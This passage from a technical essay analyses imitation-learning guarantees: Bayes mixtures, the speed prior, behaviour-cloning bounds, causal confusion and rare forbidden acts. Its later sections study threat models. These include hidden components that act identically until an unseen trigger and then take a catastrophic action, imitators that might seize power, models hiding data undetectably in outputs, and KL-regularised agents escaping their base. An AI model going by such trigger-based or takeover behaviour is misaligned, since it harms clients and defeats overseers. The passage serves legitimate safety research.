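A designer can raise the family's weight directly through fine-tuning. If a fraction λ of the fine-tuning sequences come from the people to be imitated, the rest come from the original data, and the fine-tuned network comes within η of the new mixture, then the error for these people is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare they were before. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is about the error for one source out of ten. A short record of one person may not be enough to bring the network within η of the new mixture.

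Limited data can even make the expected log loss infinite. Suppose training chooses between two models of a fair coin, one that always predicts tails and one that gives heads a probability of 1/4. If every toss in the training data is tails, training selects the first model, whose loss becomes infinite at the first head. More training tosses make this less likely but not impossible, so the expected loss remains infinite. Adding a small uniform probability to every prediction, as in a finite pool, keeps the loss finite.

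Li and Teng propose two changes to the training objective. If the training data are labelled by category of source, training can minimise the extra loss in the worst category instead of the average, and the network needs no labels afterwards. Without labels, training can minimise the average squared log loss of whole sequences, which penalises rare, very large losses more heavily. The term η/w in the bound then becomes √(η/w), where η now measures the shortfall in squared loss, and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. If η/w is 10,486, the square root is about 102. Li and Teng prove theorems about these objectives but report no experiments with them.

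### The price of exact dominance

An explicit mixture avoids the η/w term, and its bound holds on every sequence instead of in expectation, but it takes more computation. A mixture with one predictor for every 40-bit program has regret of at most 40 bits to each predictor, but it contains 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², predictors. If each took a millionth of a second to predict a symbol, one processor would need almost 13 days per symbol. Each further bit of program length raises the regret bound by 1 bit and doubles the computing time.

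Forty bits can also encode only a very short program, about 14 instructions in the seven-instruction language of Grau-Moya and colleagues. A useful pool for imitation has to consist of a few large, already trained predictors, as in the mixtures of language models.

No efficient algorithm is likely to find the right program in general without running all the others. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain why in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Learning to predict every source that an efficient program can sample from is intractable if widely held conjectures in cryptography are true. For example, a short program that contains a secret key can print an endless stream of encrypted symbols. A mixture over short programs would soon predict the stream, but if the cipher is secure, no fast predictor does noticeably better than random guessing. The result still allows for a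 fast imitator of a person, because a person's letters are not an encrypted stream.

### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a compromise in 2002, the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse a variant in which a program p of length |p| that takes t steps to print x contributes

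2^(−|p|) / t

to the probability of x. Doubling the running time therefore reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program.

By definition, if a program p prints x in t steps without randomness, the total loss on x is at most |p| + log t bits. For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps to print n symbols, this bound is about 140 bits after a million symbols, compared with 100 bits under Solomonoff's weights. Filan and colleagues also show that the extra loss grows only as log n for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n).

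Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, the speed prior is computable. Putnam's argument doesn't contradict its guarantee, because the sequence it fails to predict takes longer than polynomial time to compute. But it is still far from practical. Filan and colleagues' algorithm for their variant takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2ⁿ), and they prove that no algorithm can compute the variant in polynomial time. On sequences that are themselves easy to compute, the time falls to exponential. Schmidhuber's original version needs only polynomial time on those sequences, but Filan and colleagues could prove its loss bound only for sources without randomness. That restriction matters for imitation, since a person may answer the same letter differently on different days.

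### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Language models train on text from an enormous number of sources, so they may already approximate a very broad mixture. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) offers a proof that training approximates Solomonoff's mixture. The proof uses a trained model to construct programs that print a given text x and then continue it. Each program consists of a compressed copy of x, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed for the continuation. The model's parameters are part of the universal machine, so they add nothing to the program's length.

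Summing 2^(−length) over all seeds gives a lower bound on Solomonoff's probability for x. A lower training loss shortens the compressed copy, which brings the sum closer to Solomonoff's probability. Wan and Mei also show that the next-token probabilities calculated from this sum approximately equal the language model's own.

Wan and Mei's inequality puts a lower limit on Solomonoff's probability, so it gives no guarantee for the language model. That would require dominance, meaning that the language model gives every text at least a fixed fraction of the probability that other programs give it. A limit like Wan and Mei's exists for every computable predictor, and their construction would work just as well for one that always gives milk, lemon, sugar and honey 1/4 each. The construction also depends on building the model into the machine without counting the model's length. Sterkenburg objected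 that, with this freedom, any computable predictor counts as an approximation on a suitably chosen machine.

Wan and Mei used their theory to choose worked examples for text classification. Accuracy improved more with examples whose correct labels the model had given a low probability than with examples it already handled confidently. This result is useful for people writing prompts, but it doesn't measure how close a model is to Solomonoff's mixture.

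Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, start from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and we observe that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly 1/19 of them give each possible answer for 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because predicting the next function from earlier ones is a problem of the same kind. Any successful learner must therefore begin with a preference for some functions over others.

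Ebtekar and colleagues argue for preferring short programs that can consult all the information available to the learner. They prove that a rival predictor can beat the resulting mixture by at most a constant plus the number of bits its code contains about the data beyond what the learner could already consult. If an imitator can consult all of a person's past letters, a rival could do much better only if its code contained further information about future letters. Consulting available information also makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary, because the learner can look up any programming language available to it.

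The theorem describes an ideal with unlimited computing time, and the evidence that real networks come near it is indirect. For example, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a wide network with random parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could compute. They leave open whether this preference extends to short programs in general. They also point out that training on the outputs of random programs cannot by itself explain success on new inputs, so the networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues must have had a helpful bias before training began.

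Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance, because any approximation we can run loses the ideal's dominance over all computable predictors. The remaining advice, to include as many hypotheses as possible, doesn't require the theory. He recommends studying which assumptions a learning method makes and which data suit them. This advice is more useful for imitation because, in Li and Teng's results, a network's protection depends on how much of its training data resembles the demonstrator's behaviour, which a designer can influence.

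### Sequences chosen by an opponent

Even a network that predicts its training distribution perfectly may do badly when someone picks the sequence to defeat it. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) study systems that use next-token predictions to choose actions. Each action earns a score that depends on the next symbol, and regret is how far the system's average score per step falls below that of the best single action. For example, if a model always gives the symbol 1 a probability of 1/3, the system guesses 0 almost every time. If an opponent produces only 1s, the system is nearly always wrong, while always guessing 1 would have been right every time.

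Their remedy keeps the original model but monitors its regret. If the regret rises well above that of a simple counter of past symbols, like the one in the weighted products, the system uses the counter's predictions from then on. The regret then shrinks towards zero on long sequences, whatever the opponent does. On data from the original distribution, the system almost never switches, so the model's predictions hardly change.

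This works when the model can use the whole sequence. Mohri and colleagues show that some models limited to a fixed window of recent symbols cannot be repaired with the same window, because two sources can look identical within it but require opposite predictions. Lengthening the window solves the problem.

In a test with binary sequences of 1,024 symbols, they trained a small transformer on a source that produces a 1 with probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. A second transformer, trained to include the switch, had regret near or below zero on all eight test sources and did as well as the original on the original source. On that source, the two transformers' probabilities differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two ordinary training runs with different random starting points.

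A small explicit mixture gives similar protection for log loss. Suppose a designer combines a large network with one small model of the demonstrator, with equal prior weights. If the network gives even odds on each of 10,485 symbols, as in the rare-prefix construction, the mixture's total loss is at most 1 bit above the small model's. The mixture takes only slightly more computation than the network alone.

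## From low prediction loss to behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's

The log N bound compares how well the mixture and its components predicted an existing record. An imitator has to produce new behaviour, and its designer wants to know how far that behaviour will differ from what the demonstrator would have done. A guarantee about that difference cannot hold for arbitrary sequences, because a person could change completely after the record ends. It requires assuming that the recorded demonstrations are independent draws from one source, and that the imitator's tasks come from the same source.

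### Averaging the mixture over the demonstrations

We can treat each complete demonstration as one outcome. If the task is answering letters, a demonstration is a letter and the whole reply to it. The components predict only the replies, so the probabilities of the letters cancel when we compare two components.

Let μ be the distribution of the demonstrations, and let ξₜ be the Bayes mixture with its posterior weights after t demonstrations. Deriving the bound then takes three steps.

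1. Let the mixture predict n + 1 demonstrations, each before seeing it. On every sequence, its total loss is at most that of component i plus ln N.
2. Take expected values and subtract the loss that μ itself would have. The losses become KL divergences:

   E[ D(μ‖ξ₀) + … + D(μ‖ξₙ) ] ≤ (n + 1) D(μ‖pᵢ) + ln N

3. Let p̄ be the plain average of ξ₀, …, ξₙ. The KL divergence from μ to an average is never more than the average of the separate divergences, so dividing by n + 1 gives

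   E[ D(μ‖p̄) ] ≤ D(μ‖pᵢ) + (ln N)/(n + 1)

The last line holds for every component, including the best one. The average uses only n demonstrations, because ξₙ is the mixture after the nth. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) explains that statisticians call this average the *progressive mixture rule*. We need to average because the log N bound limits only the total excess loss, so the final mixture ξₙ could be worse than most of the earlier ones. To act on p̄, an imitator can pick t at random from 0 to n, pick a component by its posterior weight after the first t demonstrations, and let that component write the whole reply.

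In the realisable case, the demonstrator's distribution is in the pool, so the best component's divergence is zero. With 1,024 components and 1,000 demonstrations, the expected divergence is then at most 0.0069 nats for a whole reply, regardless of its length.

In the misspecified case, more demonstrations do not remove the best component's divergence. At the excess loss of 0.01 bits per word used earlier, this divergence is 6.9 nats for a 1,000-word reply, a thousand times the 0.0069 nats contributed by not knowing which component is best.

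These limits apply to the expected divergence, so an unlucky set of demonstrations can give a larger one. With an expected divergence of 0.0069 nats, there could still be a 1% chance that the actual divergence exceeds 0.69 nats. Compton, Lugosi and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation*, find the best limit that can hold with probability 1 − δ in the realisable case. Up to a constant factor, it is (ln N) ln(1/δ)/n, which grows only slowly as δ shrinks. They show that neither p̄ nor the ordinary Bayes mixture achieves this limit, and construct a more complicated combination that does.

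### From KL divergence to a difference in behaviour

Suppose that someone gives every reply a score between 0 and 1, for example for politeness, or for whether a friend takes the reply to be genuine. The largest difference that any such score can show, on average, between imitator and demonstrator is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of |μ(x) − p(x)| over all x. It is never more than the Hellinger distance, which the KL divergence limits in turn:

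difference in average score ≤ Hellinger distance ≤ √D(μ‖p)

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation directly in terms of the KL divergence D, which gives the slightly better limit √(D/2). For a divergence of 0.0069 nats, this is 0.059. Even if a judge looks for whatever distinguishes the imitator's replies from the person's and scores them from 0 to 1, the average scores will differ by at most about 6 percentage points. If scores run from 0 to R, the limit is R times as large.

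Because of the square root, halving this limit takes four times as many demonstrations. The limit is lower when the demonstrator always answers the same letter in the same way. If the imitator gives that answer probability p, its loss is −ln p, and the chance that it writes anything else is 1 − p, which is at most −ln p. The chance that the two answers differ is therefore at most the KL divergence itself, 0.0069.

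For the misspecified imitator of 1,000-word replies, the excess loss D is 6.9 nats, so the limit √(D/2) is 1.86. This limit is uninformative because scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. With ten-word replies and the same excess loss per word, it would be 0.19. A component can therefore predict each word nearly as well as possible, yet the designer may still have no guarantee about whole replies.

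### Choosing the single most likely component

A simpler imitator uses only the component that gave the demonstrations the highest probability. When the pool is the set of all parameter settings of a network, this is ordinary training with log loss, which researchers in robotics call *behaviour cloning*. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that if the demonstrator is in the pool, then with probability at least 1 − δ

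squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n

where the distance is between distributions over whole demonstrations. Its length doesn't appear in the formula.

If a component p has squared Hellinger distance h from the demonstrator's distribution μ, the expected value of √(p(x)/μ(x)) for one demonstration x is 1 − h/2. For n independent demonstrations, the expected product of these square roots is (1 − h/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh/2). This also limits the chance that p gives the whole record as high a probability as μ does. If h is above 2 ln(N/δ)/n, that chance is below δ/N. At most N components are this far from μ, so the chance that any of them gives the record as high a probability as μ does is below δ.

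The next table compares the two methods when the pool has 1,024 components, including the demonstrator, and there are 1,000 demonstrations. The limits for the averaged mixture hold in expectation, while those for the single component hold with 95% probability.

| Limit on | Averaged mixture | Single most likely component |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.0069 | none |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0069 | 0.020 |
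| Difference in any score from 0 to 1 | 0.059 | 0.14 |
| The same, if the demonstrator never varies | 0.0069 | 0.079 |

The last figure for the single component comes from a theorem of Foster and colleagues, which bounds the loss of score by four times the squared Hellinger distance if the demonstrator never varies. They also prove that a bound shrinking as 1/√n is the best possible in general for demonstrators who do vary.

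The table has no KL limit for the single component because that component may give zero probability to something the demonstrator does. Compton and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no rule for picking one component can guarantee anything about KL divergence, even when the demonstrator is in the pool. If the probabilities stay within bounds, there is a guarantee, but it is looser than the averaged mixture's. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation in Mixture Density Estimation by Maximum Likelihood* (2017) shows that the expected divergence is at most (2 + ln V) times the sum of the best component's divergence and 2(ln N)/n, where V is a bound on the densities. For the averaged mixture, the best component's divergence is multiplied by 1.

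Picking one component also wastes information when two imperfect components perform similarly. Suppose a person takes milk on 55% of days, component A always gives milk probability 0.9, and component B always gives it 0.1. A is better by 0.22 nats a day on average. But after 100 days there is about a 16% chance that B has the better record, so picking the component with the better record gives an expected divergence 0.035 nats higher than A's. The averaged mixture's expected divergence is at most (ln 2)/101, or about 0.0069 nats, higher than A's.

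### Why length need not matter

The older analysis of behaviour cloning was much more pessimistic about long tasks. Suppose the imitator makes an error at a fraction e of the steps when it follows the demonstrator's path, which is about eT errors over T steps. Each error can lead it into situations the demonstrator never entered, where it may get all the remaining steps wrong, so the total number of errors can grow as eT².

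Foster and colleagues avoid this by counting whole demonstrations instead of steps. Imitator and demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of the two we follow. The imitator's score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most this chance times R, the range of the total score. The researchers held R fixed in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap between imitator and demonstrator didn't grow with the length of the task. The results for text were broadly similar but more mixed.

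Length can still matter in two ways. If each step has its own score, R grows with T. If a component has separate parameters for each step, the number of possible components multiplies at every step, so ln N grows in proportion to T. Most networks use the same parameters at every step, which avoids the second problem.

Another exception is that the bound is for imitating people as they are, while a designer may prefer to imitate a person without their slips, such as typing errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models slips by having the demonstrator act from some other distribution with probability η at each step. It proves that matching the error-free version from recordings alone requires a number of demonstrations that in general grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^T, where T is the number of steps. With a 1% chance of a slip at each word, this factor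 is about 23,000 for a text of 1,000 words. The number of demonstrations grows only polynomially if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the learner gets into.

### When no component matches the demonstrator

No model in a realistic pool will match a person exactly, and KL divergence and Hellinger distance can then give very different answers about which model is closest. Suppose model A matches the person's letters except that the person encloses a pressed flower in one letter out of 1,000. A gives this probability zero and spreads the missing 0.001 over the other replies. The KL divergence from the person to A is infinite, but the total variation distance is only 0.001, so for any score between 0 and 1, the expected scores of the person and A differ by at most 0.001.

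If the only other component, B, has a divergence of 5 nats per letter, the bound for the averaged mixture is no better than 5 nats. More demonstrations make the imitator worse. After 100 letters, there is a 90% chance that no flower has appeared and the Bayes mixture is nearly identical to A. After 10,000 letters, a flower has almost certainly appeared, which reduces A's weight to zero and leaves the imitator writing like B.

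Smoothing fixes this case. If A gives the flower a probability of one in a billion, its divergence falls from infinity to about 0.013 nats. But smoothing works less well when the rare act takes many steps, because each step adds loss. For example, a person might write 100-word replies to letters and answer one letter in 1,000 in French.

- A matches the person in English, but gives each word of a French reply only 1/1,000 of the probability that the person's own distribution gives it.
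- B matches the person in French and almost always in English. Its one fault is that in replies to business letters, which are 69% of the total, it opens one time in five with a greeting that the person never uses.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats per letter) | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Share of letters that come out wrong | 0.1% | 14% |

A is a much better imitator than B, but B has the lower log loss. After 8,000 letters, about eight of them in French, A's total loss is roughly 4,300 nats higher than B's, so the Bayes mixture puts almost all its weight on B. The averaged mixture also mostly uses B, except for its share of early predictions from before the first French letter.

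The example adapts a construction from *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025). The problem gets worse as replies get longer. With French replies of 1,000 words, A would lose 6.9 nats per letter on average, more than a component that gave the right reply a probability of only 1% every time. In the general construction, the best component has a squared Hellinger distance of about ε, while the component with the lowest log loss has one of order εT ln W, where T is the length and W is the largest factor by which a component's probability at one step can fall below the demonstrator's.

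The damage can't grow faster than this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a matching upper limit for the single most likely component, and a similar one for the averaged mixture follows from an inequality that they quote from Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron. If p never falls below μ by more than a factor of W at any step, D(μ‖p) is at most (2 + T ln W) times the squared Hellinger distance. So the averaged mixture's expected squared Hellinger distance is at most

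(2 + T ln W) × (the best component's) + (ln N)/(n + 1)

With smoothing over a vocabulary of 50,000 words and ε = 0.00001, as in a finite pool with no zero probabilities, ln W is about 22, and the factor for 100-word replies is above 2,200. A squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, so this limit is useful only if the best component's squared distance is below about 0.0009.

Rohatgi and colleagues also ask whether another objective would work better than log loss. They prove that any method that fits a component one step at a time can have a squared Hellinger distance of order T times the best component's, even with unlimited data. The theorem applies only to methods that return a member of the pool, so it does not cover mixtures. But a Bayes mixture can have the same growth, as in the French letters example. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a hardness result that covers mixtures. Under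 a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor of T to a constant for one simple family of language models with adjustable parameters.

### Two remedies for a small pool

The hardness result concerns an infinite family, so a designer with eight trained models has more options. One is the *ρ-estimator* of Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé, which Rohatgi and colleagues apply to imitation. It picks a component as follows.

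1. For two components p and q and a demonstration x, calculate r = p(x)/q(x) and the score (1 − √r)/(1 + √r). The score lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if q gave x the higher probability.
2. Add up the scores over all demonstrations.
3. Do this for every pair, and choose the p whose worst total against any q is lowest.

In 1,000 letters, the one French letter adds 1 to the total of A against B, and each of the 690 business letters subtracts 0.056, so the total is about −38. A wins easily because a single letter can add at most 1, however improbable A made it. The chosen component's squared Hellinger distance is at most a constant times the best component's, plus a term of order ln(N/δ)/n. Neither the constant nor the added term depends on length. The constant in the proof is 68, so the guarantee is informative only when some component is close. With eight models, the method makes 64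 comparisons for each demonstration.

The other remedy keeps log loss but adds competitors. If an imitator used B for 0.7% of its letters, chosen at random, and A for the rest, its probability for a French reply would be at least 0.007 times B's. Such a reply would then add about 5 nats of loss instead of 691. The imitator's divergence from the person would be about 0.006 nats per letter, compared with 0.15 for B. The universal portfolio finds such an average without being given the right proportion, provided it treats each whole letter as one outcome. For two components and 8,001 letters, its regret is at most 5.2 nats in total, so averaging its predictions in the same way as before gives an expected divergence below 0.007 nats. The guarantee weakens more quickly as the pool grows. Compton and colleagues show that, when the demonstrator is itself an average of the components, the best possible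 expected divergence is of order N/n instead of (ln N)/n.

A third idea is to reverse the KL divergence and measure D(p‖μ), the extra loss from predicting the imitator's behaviour with the demonstrator's distribution. For the component that never encloses a flower, this is only 0.001 nats. It becomes infinite if the imitator sometimes does what the demonstrator never does, a fault that may add little to ordinary log loss even if the act is harmful. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) works out how many demonstrations this objective needs when no component matches the demonstrator. In every setting it studies, the demonstrator reveals at least the probability of each recorded action. A language model acting as the demonstrator can supply these probabilities, but a person cannot.

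### Acting on predictions

An imitator continues text it wrote itself, whereas a predictor always continues text the demonstrator wrote, so an imitator's early mistake can affect the rest of its reply. The bounds for whole demonstrations already cover this effect because they compare complete replies. They also hold when an environment responds during the exchange, as long as it responds to the imitator's actions as it would to the same actions by the demonstrator.

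This condition fails if the demonstrator knew something that the record omits. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the recordings, without this knowledge, gives each box probability 1/2 of being opened, and correctly predicts that whichever box the demonstrator opens will contain the prize. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as the demonstrator's, and therefore assigns probability 1 to the prize being inside, although the correct probability is still 1/2.

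The mistake is in the update. Write θ for what the demonstrator knew, a for the action and o for what happened next. When the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule gives each possible θ a weight proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

When the imitator acts, its choice did not depend on θ, so the middle factor has to go:

P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

In the language of causal inference, the imitator's own action is an *intervention*, and only its consequences are evidence.

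Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The demonstrator knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Under the wrong rule, when the imitator plays machine 3, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best one, against any other, by six. If the machine doesn't pay out, it divides these odds by three. The imitator therefore becomes more confident in machine 3 even when it gets nothing, which explains why it settled on a wrong machine in two of three twenty-round runs with this rule. In three runs with the corrected rule, it was playing the best machine almost every time by the end, though six runs are only an illustration.

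An imitator of letters can make the same mistake. Suppose a person writes "I enclose the cheque" only after putting one in the envelope. The imitator writes the sentence because it is probable, and if it then treats its own words as evidence, it will predict later letters as if the cheque had been sent. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem disappears if the record contains everything the demonstrator acted on, and that it is small if later observations soon reveal whatever is missing.

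### Keeping the imitator's outputs out of the record

A Bayes mixture can make a related mistake even when the demonstrator had no hidden knowledge. In the first tea example, component A's weight rose from 0.5 to 0.615 after the person ordered milk once. If the imitator itself chooses milk and the mixture updates as though the person had ordered it, the weight rises by the same amount, even though the imitator has learned nothing about the person.

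If every output of the imitator is recorded as if it were the person's, the updates eventually make the imitator nearly certain of one component without any new evidence about the person. Suppose A has weight 0.9 and B has 0.1. Because the outputs come from the mixture itself, the expected weight of A stays at 0.9 after each update. The actual weight drifts, and if the two components keep predicting differently, it ends up close to 0 or 1. For the average to remain 0.9, A's weight must end up near 1 about nine times in ten and near 0 about once in ten. In the latter case, the imitator becomes nearly certain of B, even though the person's real behaviour had counted against it.

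The remedy is to update the weights only on text from the demonstrator. The components can still read the imitator's earlier outputs as context, so that a second letter is consistent with the first.

Hidden knowledge is harder to deal with because dropping the factor P(a | θ) requires components that spell out what the demonstrator might have known, and a language model trained on letters alone doesn't separate this from everything else. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a network the corrected rule if the demonstrator, who knows the full situation, says at each step what they would have done after the network's own actions. Recordings alone are not enough in general, however many there are. Once the network's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the network's action may come from a demonstrator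 who knew something different.

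## What matching the best component does not guarantee

An imitator can have nearly the same total log loss as a perfect copy of the demonstrator and still do things the demonstrator never would. Dominance only puts a lower bound on the mixture's probabilities. If the pool contains a copy of the demonstrator, the mixture must give some probability to everything the demonstrator might do, but dominance doesn't prevent it from giving probability to other actions too.

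Suppose an accountant manages clients' savings by letter and never sends their money to a stranger. A pool of 1,000 equally weighted components contains an exact copy of the accountant, but also a component that pays a stranger in one reply out of ten. Dominance applies to this component too, so the mixture gives every reply at least 1/1,000 of the probability that this component gives it. Before any demonstrations, the mixture therefore pays a stranger with probability at least 0.1/1,000, or one in 10,000.

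Kalai, Kalai and Zamir point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) that one unsafe component makes an ordinary mixture vulnerable, and that reading the outputs may not reveal the problem. For example, a model can hide a credit card number in an ordinary picture of a horse, or a security flaw in a long piece of code, so well that no inspection can find it.

On every sequence, the mixture's probability for an act is still at most the highest probability that any component gives it. This limit rules out an act only if every component gives it probability zero, and smoothing, which keeps the log loss finite, removes all the zeros. With the earlier ε = 0.00001, an imitator that samples from smoothed components writes a randomly chosen word once every 100,000 words on average. Other guarantees for imitation have the same side effect. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves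 that the KL divergence from an expert to a behaviour-cloned copy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but the proof requires the copy's probabilities to stay above a minimum.

### How rare a forbidden act becomes

The limit on KL divergence does restrict acts that the demonstrator never takes. Let E be such an act, μ the demonstrator's distribution over whole replies and p the imitator's. If we sort all replies into those that include E and those that don't, the KL divergence between the two distributions can only fall or stay the same. The demonstrator gives the replies without E a total probability of 1, and the imitator gives them 1 − p(E). Therefore

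D(μ‖p) ≥ ln( 1 / (1 − p(E)) )

which is the same as

p(E) ≤ 1 − exp( −D(μ‖p) )

When the divergence is small, this limit is almost equal to the divergence. With 1,000 components, one of them exact, and a million demonstrations, the averaged mixture's expected divergence is at most (ln 1,000)/1,000,001, so the accountant's imitator pays a stranger in at most about 7 replies per million. A limit of one in a billion would require about 7 billion demonstrations, far more letters than anyone writes. If no component is close to the demonstrator, the limit may be useless however many demonstrations there are. For example, the earlier divergence of 6.9 nats for a 1,000-word reply gives a limit of 99.9%.

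The averaged mixture can come very close to this limit. Suppose the other 999 components match the accountant except that they pay a stranger once in 10,000 replies. The averaged mixture then pays a stranger with probability 6.9 in a million, almost exactly the limit. Most of this probability comes from predictions made before the 999 components lost their weight, so a designer could reduce it by using only the final weights. But if the 999 components instead pay a stranger five times in a million replies, they still have 87% of the weight after a million demonstrations, and the final mixture pays a stranger with probability 4.4 in a million.

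Part of the problem is the record's limited size. Someone who pays a stranger an average of three times per million replies has a 5% chance of writing a million replies without doing it once. Showing that the true rate is much lower requires a longer record or evidence from outside it.

### Situations missing from the record

The limit of 7 in a million is an average over the kinds of letter in the record. For a kind that makes up a fraction s of the letters, the limit is 7 in a million divided by s. If one letter in 100,000 contains a forged court order demanding a client's savings, the limit for replies to those letters is 69%. If only one in a million does, the formula gives more than 100%, which is no limit. A fraudster who learns that the imitator obeys forged orders can also send many more of them than the accountant ever received.

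The imitator's own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that earlier formal guarantees covered only environments that restart after each attempt. Their imitator, which queries the demonstrator when it is uncertain, doesn't need restarts.

In the extreme case, the record contains no forged orders. Suppose two components in the pool, A and B, give identical probabilities to every reply in that record, but when a forged order arrives, A refuses it and B pays it.

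Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number after every demonstration, so their ratio never changes. If the two components start with equal weights, their weights are still equal after a billion letters, and the imitator pays the first forged order with probability 1/2. If B starts with a weight of 1/1,000, it keeps that weight, so protection comes only from the prior.

Suppose the accountant answers the first forged order instead, and refuses. The mixture loses log 2, or 1 bit, and B's weight falls to zero. That is the entire log loss from the disagreement, and it would be the same if A and B had disagreed about milk or lemon in tea. But if the imitator answers the order, the client may permanently lose their savings.

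In a discussion of Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a harder case. Of N components, one is right, and all the others agree on the same catastrophic action at one decision that nobody can identify in advance. With 1,000 equally weighted components, the mixture takes that action with probability 99.9%. If the demonstrator decides instead, the mixture's loss is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That single decision uses up the whole log N bound, which the theorem allows.

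The risk is lower if the 999 faulty components fail at different decisions. Suppose the demonstrator corrects each mistake, and each correction eliminates one component. The mixture's probability of failing is 1/1,000 at the first decision, 1/999 at the next, and so on, for a total of about 6.5 expected failures. An imitator that always follows the single most likely component could fail 999 times, as Michael Cohen noted in the same discussion.

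### How much weight such components have

When two components predict the record equally well, their relative weights depend only on the prior. Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to the one with the shorter program. Christiano suggested that if the models are a trillion bits long, the intended model could easily be 100 bits longer than a harmful one that predicts equally well. The harmful model would then have about 10³⁰ times as much weight.

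Michael Cohen, however, expected the part of a harmful model that predicts what the demonstrator would do to be shorter than the whole model, since the whole must also determine when to do something else. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a similar case for trusting imitators. Some argue that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "do what a person would do", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and seize power to achieve the goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit the whole record, and that a model that acts like a person in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones is "curiously cumbersome". They also point out that no person has ever gained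 total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly.

Their argument implies that such exceptions are improbable, which is enough if the imitator only samples from its predictions and the exceptions have tiny weights. The argument is less reassuring when the imitator faces something no person has faced, because the record contains no examples of how people respond to it. The argument also does not cover systems that search for the exceptions.

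### Agents that stay close to an imitator

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system called an *agent* to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Developers often train language models this way after the models have learned to predict text. Because the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want, they may also limit the KL divergence from the agent to the original predictor, or *base model*. This is meant to stop the agent from doing anything that the people who wrote the base model's training text would not do.

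This limit applies to D(agent‖base), whereas training an imitator lowers D(demonstrator‖imitator). If the base were the distribution of the accountant, who never pays strangers, an agent with any chance of paying one would have infinite divergence from it. But suppose the base is an imitator that pays a stranger in 6.9 replies per million. An agent can then pay a stranger every time with a divergence of 11.9 nats, or about 11% of the time with only 1 nat. A thousand times as many demonstrations could reduce the imitator's probability to 6.9 in a billion, but the divergence for paying every time would rise only to 18.8 nats.

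*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the agent and the demonstrator can both be arbitrarily close to the base while the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. This happens, for example, if the base and the agent both pay a stranger in one reply out of 1,000 and the demonstrator never does.

Their main theorem concerns an agent whose base is Solomonoff's mixture after a long record of trusted human actions. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. The theorem says that, from then on, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns close to the highest possible expected reward, while its total divergence from the base is less than Δ bits. Δ is the sum of four program lengths:

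- the length of the shortest program that calculates the reward
- the length of the shortest program that recognises E
- the length of a program for a number that sets the level of reward to aim for
- a small constant for the search procedure.

The proof is a larger version of the example with the forged order.

1. Take any component of the mixture and write a modified version that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with the chosen level of reward and follows it.
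2. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the modified components together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking policy. By dominance, the mixture gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. The policy's divergence from the mixture is therefore at most Δ bits.

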